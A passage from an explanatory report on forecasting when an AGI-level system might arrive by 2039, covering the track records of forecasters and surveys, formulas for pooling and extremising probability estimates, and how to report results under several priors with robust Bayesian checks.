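| SWE-bench Verified, software problems | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, hacking challenges | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, advanced mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
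| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The forecasts for RE-Bench and FrontierMath were almost exactly right. The FrontierMath forecast was easier than it looks, because OpenAI's o3 model raised the record to 24% while the survey was open. Epoch AI described the OSWorld forecast as fairly close, but that was before it corrected the result from 66.3% to 72.6%.

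The forecasts of AI's effects were worse. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple in a year, as it had before. The survey's starting figure was out of date, but tripling the correct one, $6.4 billion, would still have given only $19.2 billion, so extending a trend doesn't guarantee an accurate forecast. Respondents also gave probabilities of 60%, 30% and 65% that OpenAI would raise its official risk ratings in three areas, and it raised all three. Their average Brier score on these questions was 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by answering 50% each time. Three questions judged by one company are too few to show much, but the 2039 question is about work in the economy, and this well-informed group was less reliable on questions of that kind.

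### Grading AI 2027

The AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2027*, by contrast, overestimated the pace of progress in 2025. The project's own review, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (early 2026), concludes that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace. If that pace had continued, events the scenario placed at the end of 2027 would have come in mid-2029.

The average of 65% combines very different results. Revenue was ahead of the scenario, according to an author's comment on the blog Second Thoughts. The speed-up of AI research was far behind, but much of that gap came from a change in measurement. The AI Futures Project explains that the scenario came out before METR published its study of how much AI helps programmers. After seeing the study, the authors decided that they had set the starting value for early 2025 too high. They thought the speed-up had only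 reached that value by late 2025. A forecast can therefore seem wrong about the rate of progress because its starting value was wrong.

The group's later estimates of the pace were higher. The grade measures only one story's accuracy, so it can't show whether the authors' probabilities were calibrated. Lifland says in AXRP's podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the scenario's timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when they started writing. If a forecaster's medians are calibrated, events should come later than the median about half the time.

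Others were much too optimistic. *2025 in AI predictions* collects public statements, including Elon Musk's prediction that AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025. The engineer Aidan McLau gave a 60% chance that an OpenAI reasoning model would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year, and the programmer Victor Taelin offered to bet up to $100,000 that his company would have AGI by the end of the year. We can't calculate an error rate from a collection of memorable statements. But together with *AI 2027*, it is a reason not to correct for the superforecasters' caution by moving every AI forecast earlier.

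### Does short-run accuracy carry over?

These results would matter little for 2039 if accuracy over three years were unrelated to accuracy over thirteen. The tournament was partly meant to find out whether the most accurate participants held distinctive views about the long run. So far they don't, as the correlations between accuracy on the 38 questions and estimates of various risks by 2100 were all close to zero. Someone who trusted only the most accurate quarter of participants would therefore still not know whether to worry more or less about AI.

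A correlation near zero could also come from noisy scores. Suppose the correlation between real skill and views on risk is 0.3, but only 30% of the variation in people's scores reflects skill. The expected correlation between scores and views is then 0.3 × √0.3, or about 0.16. With 169 participants, that would be barely distinguishable from zero. So we can't use the scores so far to decide whom to believe, but skill may still matter for long-run questions.

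The 2025 survey is more relevant to the 2039 question because it compared people by when they expected advanced AI. Those who expected it by 2030 forecast higher test scores but were about as accurate as those who expected it later. Epoch AI suggests one reason by comparing Lifland with Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize who thinks AGI is decades away. A crucial difference between them is how much they think a high test score shows about general ability.

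A record of accurate benchmark forecasts is only limited evidence that a forecaster will be right about milestones that are hard to measure. A forecaster could predict every test score perfectly until 2039 and still be wrong about whether a system with those scores could do an accountant's job.

### Forecasts that waited 25 years

A few forecasts from the last century are old enough to test long-range skill. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, scored predictions that 13 people made in 1988 and 34 made in 1997. The forecasters gave the probability that particular countries would declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also forecast whether particular borders would change. Forecasters spent about a minute on each country and gave probabilities in steps of 10%.

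The table shows average Brier scores for the 25-year forecasts, where lower is better. The last column shows the score from always forecasting the rate at which such events turned out to happen, which nobody could have known beforehand.

| Subject | Experts | Other forecasters | Always "no change" | True frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Borders | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.17 |

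Both groups beat both rules, which is evidence that some people can forecast politics decades ahead. The nuclear experts gave an average probability of 72% to the countries that declared weapons and 9% to those that didn't, while the other forecasters gave 52% and 13%. On borders, expertise made no difference, and errors grew two and a half times as fast with the length of the forecast.

The nuclear result is based on few events. Five predictions came true, but they involved only India, Pakistan and North Korea, because researchers asked about Pakistan and North Korea in both years. India and Pakistan also tested weapons in the same year, partly in response to each other. Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge this. They also acknowledge that they picked subjects that change slowly, to give forecasters a fair chance, and that the period was fairly calm.

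Forecasting thirteen years ahead seems harder for AI than for borders or nuclear programmes. Only 12% of the nuclear cases and 23% of the border cases changed in 25 years, so a forecaster could do well by identifying the few countries at risk. In 1997, anyone could find out which countries had an active weapons programme. AI capabilities change every few months, and nobody has a comparable list of signs that a system will soon be able to do every office job. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that expertise helped with nuclear weapons because the engineering behind a bomb is well understood, unlike the causes of border changes. AGI forecasts seem more like the border questions in this respect.

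The forecasters also estimated the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat. The nuclear experts gave 5% for the first ten years and 11% for the first 25, while the others gave 13% and 18%. No one used one, so the experts scored better. For 100 years, the two groups gave 40% and 42%, so knowing which group had been more accurate wouldn't change the long-range estimate. A nuclear attack before 2007 would have reversed their ranking, giving the experts an average penalty of 0.85 against 0.73 for the others, and a single event could also reverse the ranking of today's AI forecasters.

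### What each source can claim, and what 2030 could add

AI experts have had a modest advantage in forecasting test scores two or three years ahead. Superforecasters have matched experts across subjects and been well ahead of the public, though their low estimates for AI tests deserve some upward correction. That correction doesn't favour the experts on the 2039 question, because the superforecasters' median date for AGI is now three years earlier than the experts'. Metaculus has done well on a small number of AI questions, but that doesn't validate its AGI dates. Extrapolating trends has been hard to beat over short periods, except when growth sped up, as it did for revenue. None of these studies tests interval-valued priors.

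The tournament's next questions resolve in 2030, eight years after people answered them. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%. If he does, the Bayes factor in favour of the experts' forecast is 9. If he doesn't, the factor in favour of the superforecasters' is 0.99/0.91, or less than 1.1, so the most likely result would barely help us decide which group to trust.

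Other 2030 questions are about the share of people in rich countries who have jobs and the share of the American economy that comes from software. These are more useful for the 2039 question than another question about exam scores, because they test whether forecasters can predict AI's effects on work. The Forecasting Research Institute also plans to check whether people who forecast well over five to eight years hold different views about long-term risks. It could also check whether those who did best on the first 38 questions do best again. If they do, a short track record should count for more in a thirteen-year forecast, especially if they also do better on questions unrelated to AI test scores.

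*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends frequent tournaments on AI milestones 6 to 24 months away. These would give each forecaster a much less noisy score, but only over the range where we already have the most evidence. Organisers could learn more by also asking forecasters, before each result is known, how it would change their probability for 2039. Nobody could score those answers until 2039, but organisers could check whether forecasters later revise their probabilities as they said they would.

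## Whether and how to merge the estimates into one

No source has a good enough record to be relied on alone for a thirteen-year question, so an analyst with several estimates has to decide whether to merge them. A single number is easier to use, for example when a minister compares it with a threshold or an economist puts it into a model. If the estimates differ partly through random error, merging them also cancels some of that error. But merging hides how far apart the estimates were, and the result depends on the formula used.

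Suppose three sources put the probability of the 2039 system at 3%, 20% and 60%. These figures are illustrative, but the rule of succession, LEAP's experts and a forecaster who trusts METR's trend could produce similar ones.

### The mean, the median and the geometric mean of odds

The arithmetic mean, which statisticians call the linear pool, adds up the probabilities and divides by how many there are. The median is the middle one. The geometric mean of odds, or logarithmic pool, turns each probability p into odds, o = p/(1 − p), multiplies the k odds together and takes the kth root:

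pooled odds = (o₁ × o₂ × … × oₖ)^(1/k)

Here the odds are 0.031, 0.25 and 1.5. Their product is 0.0116 and its cube root is 0.226, which is a probability of 18%.

| Formula | Result | What it preserves |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 28% | Probabilities of separate periods still add up |
| Median | 20% | The middle view, however extreme the others are |
| Geometric mean of odds | 18% | The force of very small and very large probabilities |

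All three treat the sources equally, whereas Cooke's method would weight them by their performance on seed questions.

Two committee members' estimates illustrate the adding-up property. One gave a 5% probability to arrival by 2032 and 12% to arrival from 2033 to 2039, while the other gave 10% and 7%, so both gave 17% to arrival by 2039. Averaging their probabilities for each period gives 7.5% and 9.5%, which also add up to 17%. Logarithmic pooling gives 7.1% and 9.2%, which add up to only 16.3%.

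The mean's Brier score is also guaranteed to be no worse than the average of the individual scores, as *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) explains. If the 2039 system arrives, the three sources' scores average 0.58 and the mean scores 0.52. The logarithmic pool scores 0.66, which is worse than the average, so it has no such guarantee.

The mean barely reacts to strong evidence against an event. If the lowest source changes its answer from 3% to 0.03%, the mean moves from 28% to 27%, while the logarithmic pool drops from 18% to 5%. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) explains that the logarithm of the odds measures the strength of evidence, so the logarithmic pool is the belief of someone whose evidence is as strong as the sources' average. This sensitivity helps if the 0.03% comes from real knowledge and hurts if it comes from carelessness. A single answer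 of zero makes the whole pool zero.

The right formula depends on why the sources differ. Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026), in *Every pooling rule has its world*, show that the mean is exactly right when one of several cases applies and nobody knows which. Suppose a claim about "Cambridge" is 30% likely to be true if it refers to the English city and 80% likely if it refers to the one in Massachusetts. If the two readings are equally likely, the claim is 55% likely to be true. The post *Average probabilities, not log odds* considers someone who gets estimates of 1% and 10% from two experts and doesn't know which expert to trust. The mean is 5.5% and the logarithmic pool is 3.2%. The mean makes sense if one expert is right and the other is wrong, but less sense if each has part of the evidence.

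### Updating before or after pooling

Suppose an AI system runs a firm's accounts for a year, and all three sources give this evidence a Bayes factor of 3. Their probabilities rise to 8%, 43% and 82%, with a mean of 44%. If the analyst averages the original probabilities first, the mean is 28%, which updates to 53%. The logarithmic pool gives 40% whether the analyst pools before or after updating.

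A pooling formula is externally Bayesian if pooling and then updating on shared evidence gives the same result as updating and then pooling. The logarithmic pool has this property, but the mean does not. *LLM-Prior* (2025) cites a proof that only the logarithmic pool has it, but the proof requires extra conditions. On a yes-or-no question, the median of three sources also has it, because shared evidence multiplies every source's odds by the same factor and so leaves the same source in the middle.

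A footnote in Lohn's brief describes external Bayesianity as meaning that the order of combining experts doesn't matter. That is a different property, and the logarithmic pool doesn't have it. Pooling 3% with 20% and then the result with 60% gives 27%, but pooling 20% with 60% first and adding the 3% last gives 12%.

Updating the mean gives a different result from averaging the sources' updated estimates, but that isn't necessarily a reason to reject the mean. Suppose the year of accounts was 60% likely if the 2039 system will arrive and 20% likely if it won't. The source that put the system's arrival at 60% then gave the year of accounts a 44% chance, and the source that put it at 3% gave it a 21% chance. If only one source can be right, the one that gave the event a higher chance should gain weight after the event happens. Updating the mean makes this adjustment automatically, while averaging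 the updated estimates with equal weights doesn't.

*Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) notes that no formula can be externally Bayesian and also keep probabilities adding up, except by adopting one source's answers, which isn't pooling. It also cites statisticians who consider both tests misguided, because a pool isn't one person's belief and needn't behave like one.

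External Bayesianity also concerns only evidence that every source has. *Joining and splitting models with Markov melding* (2016) points out that it doesn't apply when sources have separate data. If just one of the three sources learns something with a Bayes factor of 3, the logarithmic pool's odds rise by a factor of only 1.44, the cube root of 3. Anyone who learned it directly would triple their odds. *Dual Boundary Condition Inference* (2026) describes a separate test for this case, and a formula passes that test only if it counts private evidence in full.

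### Extremising

*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) describes three advisers who each tell a president that an operation has a 70% chance of success. One has satellite data, one breaks codes and one has human informants. All three pooling formulas give 70%. But if each adviser started at 50%, each found evidence with a Bayes factor of 7/3, and a president who combines all their evidence should be 93% confident. If the advisers had all read the same report, the president should stay at 70%.

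Extremising corrects for pooling estimates that are based on separate information. The analyst usually raises the pooled odds to a power greater than 1, which pushes the probability away from 50%. With an exponent of 1.5, the logarithmic pool of 3%, 20% and 60% falls from 18% to about 10%.

However, pushing an average away from 50% is right only if the forecasters started at 50%. Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues explain in *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (2017) that every forecast already includes the forecasters' shared prior. An average therefore counts the prior several times and tends to stay too close to it. In Phoenix, for example, it rains on about 10% of days. If two forecasters start from that rate, have separate evidence and both forecast a 30% chance of rain, their combined evidence supports 62%. Pushing away from 50% with an exponent of 1.5 would instead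 lower the forecast to 22%.

The same problem affects AGI forecasts. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* argues that someone who reads ten essays that each give AGI about a 20% chance of arriving within 20 years should settle on a probability below 20%, if the essays draw on different sources. That follows if the essayists started at 50%, since two such essays would then justify 6%. But if they started at the 3.4% given by the rule of succession, two would justify 64%.

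How far to push the pooled estimate depends on how much information the forecasters share. For k equally informed forecasters whose information has a correlation of ρ, Lichtendahl and colleagues derive a weight of 1/((k − 1)ρ + 1) for each. On the log-odds scale, this corresponds roughly to an exponent of k/((k − 1)ρ + 1). The table applies this exponent to the pool of 3%, 20% and 60%.

| Correlation | Exponent | Pushed away from 50% | Pushed away from 3.4% |
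|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 1% | 90% |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 10% | 36% |
| 0.9 | 1.07 | 17% | 21% |
| 1 | 1 | 18% | 18% |

An analyst who extremises AGI forecasts without stating the prior could therefore be pushing them in the wrong direction.

### Tests on real forecasts

Extremising has a good record on ordinary questions, and it generally improved the average forecast in the tournament where most superforecasters earned their title. According to *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, an accurate algorithm would have turned a diverse group's 30% into 15% or 10%, which takes an exponent of about 2 to 2.6. But *Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015) reports that teams of superforecasters often needed little or no extremising, because their members knew a lot and had already shared it. *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued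 Forecasts* (2015) draws the same contrast between close collaborators and forecasters with widely different sources.

*Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) compared simple formulas on the first thirty forecasts for each tournament question, and the median generally did better than the mean because outliers affect it less. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* prefers the logarithmic pool for combining repeated runs of an AI forecaster. If four runs give 95% and a failed one gives 50%, the mean falls to 86% but the logarithmic pool falls only to 91%. This preference is based on empirical results, although the theory favours the mean.

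Lichtendahl and colleagues used their own formula to combine three statistical models' predictions for about a million home loans and 73,000 used cars. The formula was more accurate than existing methods. The base rates were 8.5% for loan defaults and 12.3% for defective cars, so a method that assumed a base rate of 50% was at a disadvantage.

We can't tell from these results which exponent to use for the 2039 question. Analysts can choose an exponent for elections or loans by checking hundreds of past outcomes, but they have no similar set of resolved questions about AGI, and even the base rate is in dispute.

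### Making the sources answer the same question

Pooling assumes that all the estimates are for the same event, which is rarely true of AI milestones. Suppose Metaculus gives its stronger AGI question a 76% chance of resolving "yes" by the end of 2039, and LEAP gives the 2039 system a 20% chance. Their mean, 48%, is not the probability of either event.

The analyst should convert both first. For Metaculus, this takes the same formula as a benchmark proxy. If the 2039 system is 30% likely when Metaculus's milestone has arrived and 2% likely when it hasn't, the converted figure is

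0.76 × 0.30 + 0.24 × 0.02 = 23%

LEAP's 20% is the probability of a panel's verdict, and the earlier correction for the panel's possible errors converted it to a credence of about 18%. Conversion lowers the mean of the estimates from 48% to 21% and removes most of the disagreement between them. But the 30% used to convert Metaculus's figure is a guess. Values from 15% to 60% would give a converted figure from 12% to 46%, so the analyst should use that range when pooling the estimates.

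Estimates given as dates need converting to probabilities too. Cooke and colleagues warn against averaging the ends of experts' ranges. Suppose one expert's 90% range for the system's arrival is 2028–2032 and another's is 2050–2060. Averaging the ends gives 2039–2046, which overlaps with neither range and implies only about a 5% chance of arrival before 2039. But the first expert is at least 95% sure that the system will arrive by then, and the second gives that less than a 5% chance, so the mean of their probabilities is about 50%.

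### Counting shared evidence once

LEAP's panellists can read METR's results and Metaculus's forecasts, and Metaculus users can read LEAP's reports. For experts who have reviewed the same articles, Lohn suggests logarithmic pooling instead of Dempster's or Yager's rule. Logarithmic pooling avoids counting the articles twice, but it dilutes anything that only one expert knows.

If the experts can say what they share, there is a better correction. Suppose two forecasters start at 3.4% and both give METR's trend a Bayes factor of 4. One also has private evidence with a factor of 1.5, and the other has private evidence with a factor of 2. They report 17% and 22%. Someone who knew everything would multiply the prior odds by 4, 1.5 and 2 and reach 30%. To get this from the two reports, multiply their odds and divide by the odds that the shared evidence alone supports:

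combined odds = (0.211 × 0.282) / 0.141 = 0.42

The logarithmic pool of the two reports is 20%, which is too low, but treating METR's trend as separate evidence for each forecaster gives 63%, which is far too high.

A standard exponent can't replace this list of evidence. Tammet and colleagues simulated pairs of sources that shared one observation and each had another of their own. The best exponent was 1.2, compared with 2 for fully separate evidence and 1 for identical evidence. Some error remained whatever exponent they used, because the right adjustment depended on what the sources had observed.

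When nobody can list the evidence, the analyst can at least group sources by what they mainly rely on. Suppose two more forecasters who trust METR's trend add estimates of 55% and 65% to the original three. The mean of all five is 41%. If the analyst first averages the three trend-based forecasts into a single 60%, the overall mean is 28%, the same as for the original three. How finely to divide the groups is a judgement, but grouping is better than giving a method more weight just because more forecasters use it.

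### When the spread comes from priors

Two forecasters could give the 2039 system 15% and 48% even if both used a Bayes factor of 5, because one started from Davidson's first-trial probability of 1/300 and the other from Laplace's 1/2. The only way to tell whether they disagree about the evidence is to ask each for the prior and the Bayes factor separately. If the Bayes factors differ, the forecasters may be able to move closer together by sharing what they know. If only the priors differ, neither has information that would help the other, and pooling their answers adds none.

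The pooled number also depends on which priors the analyst lists. The four first-trial probabilities from 1/1,000 to 1/2 give a mean of 6.8% for 2039. Adding 1/3,000 and 1/10,000 lowers the mean to 4.6%, even though there is no new evidence about AI.

After the eight-week debate about AI catastrophe, the worried group's median estimate was 20% and the sceptics' was 0.12%. The gap seemed to come mostly from their different general outlooks. Averaging the two medians gives 10%, and pooling them logarithmically gives 1.7%. A government that received only one of these combined figures would not know that the worried group's estimate was more than 150 times the sceptics'.

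In such cases, it is better to keep the estimates separate and label each with its prior. Giving only the lowest and highest loses too much information. *Reliable Uncertain Evidence Modeling in Bayesian Networks by Credal Networks* (2018) points out that if one source is near 0% and another near 100%, the interval covers almost every possible probability, even if all the other sources agree. An analyst who has to supply one figure can use the logarithmic pool, which will treat later shared evidence consistently. But they shouldn't extremise the result, because differences between priors are not separate pieces of evidence.

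## Reporting results under several plausible priors

An analyst who keeps several estimates separate still has to write them up for someone who will act on them. "Between 6% and 48%" is accurate but not much help, because it doesn't tell readers what they would have to believe to get 6% or 48%. A useful write-up contains seven things:

1. the exact question
2. each prior, with a reason for including it
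3. the priors left out, with the reason
4. the evidence, expressed as a Bayes factor
5. a table of the resulting probabilities
6. the assumption that moves the result most
7. the conclusions that hold in every cell of the table

### The question and the priors

For the 2039 system, the question is whether it will exist and be on sale by the end of that year, whatever a panel says about it. The write-up should also state whether the answer allows for a deliberate slowdown, as this one does. Forecasters can overlook this. Lifland and colleagues admit that their documentation used to imply that they allowed for a slowdown, while some of them were explicitly assuming that there wouldn't be one.

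The four priors of 1.2%, 3.4%, 7.1% and 15.5% come from the rule of succession. The first three use the low end of Davidson's range for the first-trial probability, his preferred value of 1/300, and the high end. The fourth uses Laplace's 1/2, which Davidson rejected, but it is worth including because it is close to the highest prior the rule can give.

The four priors don't cover the full range that someone could defend. In his report for Open Philanthropy, Davidson thought it would be hard to justify a first-trial probability below 1/3000. That value would give a prior of 0.4%, which a Bayes factor of 5 raises to only 2.1%. The four priors also exclude versions that count trials by computing power, because those need a new forecast of what companies will spend. Davidson's highest result from such a version was 28% for 2036, which a Bayes factor of 5 would raise to 66%. The write-up should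 therefore state that someone could defend a prior higher than 15.5%.

### Defending the Bayes factor

To defend a Bayes factor, the analyst has to state how likely the evidence was if the system will arrive by 2039 and how likely it was if the system won't. People tend to neglect the second probability. Stating both lets a critic identify which one they dispute. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that AI had progressed faster over 18 months than superforecasters, AI experts and he himself had expected. Suppose such a surprise was 60% likely if the system will arrive by 2039 and 30% likely if it won't. The Bayes factor is then 2. A critic who thinks AI could easily beat expectations on tests and still fail at most office jobs might raise the 30% to 50%, which lowers the factor to 1.2.

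Counting evidence twice is the most common way to get a factor that is too high. *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (Shiller, Duffy and colleagues, 2026) borrows Wittgenstein's example of a man who doubts a newspaper story and buys a second copy of the same paper to check it. The model, which assesses whether AI systems are conscious, uses 206 pieces of evidence and groups related ones to reduce this problem. For example, twenty tests of grammar can't outweigh two tests of meaning by number alone, because each set affects the result only through the broader ability it measures.

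The same approach works for the 2039 question. METR's time horizons, OpenAI's records of its agents' work and the speed-up at Anthropic all bear on whether AI is close to automating software work. Suppose that this is 90% likely to be true if the 2039 system will arrive and 18% likely if it won't. Suppose also that each of the three results was three times as likely if it is true. With k results, the combined factor is

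(0.9 × 3ᵏ + 0.1) / (0.18 × 3ᵏ + 0.82)

| Results counted | Combined factor | Factor from treating them as unrelated |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| 2 | 3.4 | 4.2 |
| 3 | 4.3 | 8.7 |
| Any number | at most 5 | no limit |

Even certainty that AI is about to automate software work would justify a factor of only 0.9/0.18, or 5. The main table can therefore reasonably use factors of 2 and 5, which correspond roughly to one such result and to that certainty. A higher factor would require evidence about other kinds of office work.

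In this example, the third result multiplies the odds by only 1.3. Similarly, Zvi Mowshowitz thinks people who changed their forecasts after METR's report on Anthropic should have made much of that change months earlier, because Anthropic and OpenAI had already been describing how fast they were moving.

An analyst can also count the same evidence twice, once in the prior and once in the factor. The four priors already include the 70 years without AGI, so the analyst can't use those years again as evidence against AGI. Likewise, a prior that counts trials by computing power already includes the growth of computing power, so the factor should leave that growth out.

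### The table and what it supports

Suppose a retraining scheme costs £1 billion and would save £10 billion if the 2039 system arrives. The scheme is worth paying for if the probability of arrival is above 10%. Bold marks the cells where this is the case.

| First-trial probability | Prior | Bayes factor 2 | Bayes factor 5 | Factor needed to reach 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/1000 | 1.2% | 2.4% | 5.7% | 9.1 |
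| 1/300 | 3.4% | 6.6% | **15.0%** | 3.2 |
| 1/100 | 7.1% | **13.3%** | **27.8%** | 1.4 |
| 1/2 | **15.5%** | **26.8%** | **47.8%** | 0.6 |

The last column helps a minister who would give the evidence a factor other than 2 or 5. With Davidson's preferred prior, the scheme is worthwhile if that factor is above about 3. With Laplace's, it is worthwhile unless the evidence counts against the system.

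Five of the eight cells that include new evidence favour the scheme, but that majority shouldn't decide the question, because the analyst chose the rows and could change the count by adding more near the top or the bottom.

The first-trial probability affects the result most. Raising it from 1/1000 to 1/2 multiplies the odds by 15, while raising the Bayes factor from 2 to 5 multiplies them by 2.5. Without Laplace's prior, the rows still differ by a factor of 6.3. The evidence would be the bigger source of disagreement if some experts assigned it a Bayes factor of 2 and others assigned it more than 30, which is possible if some expect AI to take over AI research next year.

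Two conclusions hold in all eight cells. The system has at least a 2% chance of arriving by 2039, so any precaution worth taking at 2% is justified. It is also more likely not to arrive by then, though only just in the bottom right-hand cell, where a factor of 5.5 instead of 5 would make the chances even. An analyst should therefore claim that this holds throughout the table, and not that it holds under every reasonable assumption. The result could read:

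The chance that the 2039 system will arrive in time depends mainly on how hard AGI seemed before anyone had tried to build it. If we give recent progress a Bayes factor of 5, the chance is 6%, 15% or 28% for first-trial probabilities in the range Davidson favoured, and 48% for Laplace's. With a factor of 2, the chances are 2%, 7%, 13% and 27%. A scheme that is worth its cost if the chance is above 10% is therefore justified under some of these priors but not others. Priors based on computing power, which we left out, could give higher figures.

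### Other estimates beside the table

Estimates from panels and platforms belong next to the table, each with the question forecasters were asked. Adding them as extra rows would suggest that the forecasters were all asked the analyst's question.

| Source | Estimate | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | About 20% by 2039 | Will most of the panel agree that the system exists? |
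| AI Impacts survey | Even chance by 2042 | When could machines do every task better and more cheaply than people? |
| AI Impacts survey | Even chance by 2098 | When could machines do every occupation better and more cheaply than people? |
| Metaculus | Even chance by October 2032 | When will one system pass a long Turing test, written exams, programming problems and a model-building task? |
| Kalshi | 44 cents in April 2026 | Will OpenAI announce AGI before 2030? |
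| Lifland and colleagues | Likely in 2027 | When will a superhuman AI researcher arrive, if nobody substantially slows AI down? |

For each prior, we can calculate how strong the evidence must be to reach the experts' 20%. A prior of 3.4% requires a Bayes factor of about 7. An expert who gives 20% may think the evidence is that strong or may have started from a higher prior, and the survey has no question that distinguishes the two.

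Readers with a threshold in mind would also benefit from knowing how many experts gave estimates above it. In the AI Impacts survey, researchers estimated the chance that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Portfolio reports that the average answer was about 18%, with 51% of the researchers giving at least 10% and 26% giving at least 25%. A panel could publish the same kind of figures for the 2039 question.

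### Robust Bayesian analysis

Statisticians have studied this kind of check since the 1980s as robust Bayesian analysis. *Approximate Models and Robust Decisions* (2014) traces it to the statistician James Berger's objection that nobody can state a prior exactly, especially in a limited time. If the prior is only roughly right, we need to know whether a slightly different one would change the answer. *Fast Measurements of Robustness to Changing Priors in Variational Bayes* (2016) calls a result non-robust if reasonable changes to the inputs make a meaningful difference to something important. The case for the retraining scheme is non-robust because it depends on which of the four priors we use.

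Global methods find the lowest and highest result across a whole set of priors, such as the 5.7% and 47.8% in the table. Local methods start from one prior and measure how fast the result changes when the prior changes a little. If p is the prior and B is the Bayes factor, the rate is

B / (1 − p + Bp)²

At a prior of 3.4% and a Bayes factor of 5, each extra percentage point on the prior adds about 3.9 points to the posterior. At a prior of 15.5%, it adds about two. A local method like this is quick, but it doesn't show the result under a very different prior that someone else might hold.

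In *Detecting and diagnosing prior and likelihood sensitivity with power-scaling*, Kallioinen, Paananen and colleagues (2021) strengthen or weaken the prior and the evidence separately, by raising each to a power, and measure how much the result changes. If the result changes with the prior but hardly at all with the evidence, the evidence is weak. If it changes with both, the prior and the evidence may conflict.

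For a yes-or-no question, this means raising the prior odds or the Bayes factor to a power. With a prior of 3.4% and a Bayes factor of 5, raising the prior odds to the powers 0.8 and 1.25 gives answers of 25.6% and 7.1%. Raising the Bayes factor to the same powers gives 11.3% and 20.8%. The result is sensitive to both, but more to the prior. A power below 1 pulls the prior towards 50%, which is no more natural a starting point for AGI than any other, so this is a test of sensitivity and not a way to choose a better prior.

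The lowest and highest results also leave out most of what the analyst has calculated. *A Bayesian computer model analysis of Robust Bayesian analyses* (2017) treats a search for the range alone as perfunctory, and recommends mapping the results for all the inputs so that experts can look up their own. For the 2039 system, the analyst can simply print the formula:

probability = Bp / (1 − p + Bp)

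A reader with a prior of 5% who assigns the evidence a Bayes factor of 3 gets a posterior of 13.6%, although neither input appears in the table.

### Published forecasts that depend on a prior

Davidson's report follows most of the seven steps. It describes its probabilities as reasonable degrees of belief and not objective chances, gives reasons for its inputs, and links to a tool where readers can enter their own. It also sets out what lies behind its range of 1% to 18%:

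| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-trial probability | 1/1000 | 1/300 | 1/100 |
| Start of serious effort | 1956 | 85% on 1956, 15% on 2000 | 20% on 1956, 80% on 2000 |
| Weight on calendar years | 50% | 30% | 10% |
| Weight on research effort | 30% | 30% | 40% |
| Weight on computing power | 0% | 30% | 40% |
| Weight on AGI being impossible | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| **AGI by 2036** | **1%** | **8%** | **18%** |
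| **AGI by 2100** | **5%** | **20%** | **35%** |

This comparison changes nearly all the inputs together, so it doesn't show which one matters most, but another of Davidson's tables does. If we keep calendar years as trials and change only the first-trial probability, the result for 2036 goes from 1% to 9%. If we keep the central first-trial probability and change only the kind of trial, the result goes from 4% to 15%.

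The AI Futures Project publishes a separate forecast for each author and lists the reasons when the dates change. A reader who rejects one of those reasons, such as Kokotajlo's lower requirement for an Automated Coder, can adjust Kokotajlo's date. This is more useful than a joint median, although colleagues who share data and a model will produce more similar forecasts than people who don't.

Shiller and colleagues, mostly at the research organisation Rethink Priorities, are even more cautious about their prior. Their model combines 13 views of what consciousness requires. It starts every system at a 1-in-6 chance of being conscious, partly because this prior makes the differences between systems easy to see. The final probabilities were 8% for language models from 2024, 49% for chickens, 85% for humans and 0.6% for ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s. The researchers warn against concluding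 that the language models have an 8% chance of being conscious. They add in their summary, *digital consciousness model results and key takeaways*, that anyone unsure of the prior should be just as unsure of the final probability.

One study of consciousness in language models, chickens and humans reran its model with average priors of 10%, 50% and 90%. The final probabilities changed a lot, but the evidence always counted against consciousness in the language models and for it in chickens and humans, and the order of the systems stayed the same. The study therefore emphasises those results and gives approximate Bayes factors of 28 for humans, 4.6 for chickens and 0.43 for the language models. With a Bayes factor of 0.43, a 50% prior for the language models falls to about 30%.

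These overall factors depend on the prior because the model updates each view separately and then averages the results. From a prior of 16.7%, the probability of consciousness rose to 57% under the view most favourable to the language models and fell to 2% under the least favourable. If these were the only two views and had equal weight, their average would rise to 29.5%, and the evidence would seem to support consciousness. With a prior of 50%, the average would fall to about 48%, and the same evidence would seem to count against it. The full set of 13 views doesn't reverse in this way, but it would be safer to report a Bayes factor for each view.

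Shiller and colleagues also tested how much their results depend on the strength they gave each piece of evidence. When they replaced nine grades of strength with five, the direction of the results stayed the same, but the probability that humans are conscious under one leading theory fell from about 80% to 40%. A table with several priors but only one Bayes factor would not show this uncertainty.

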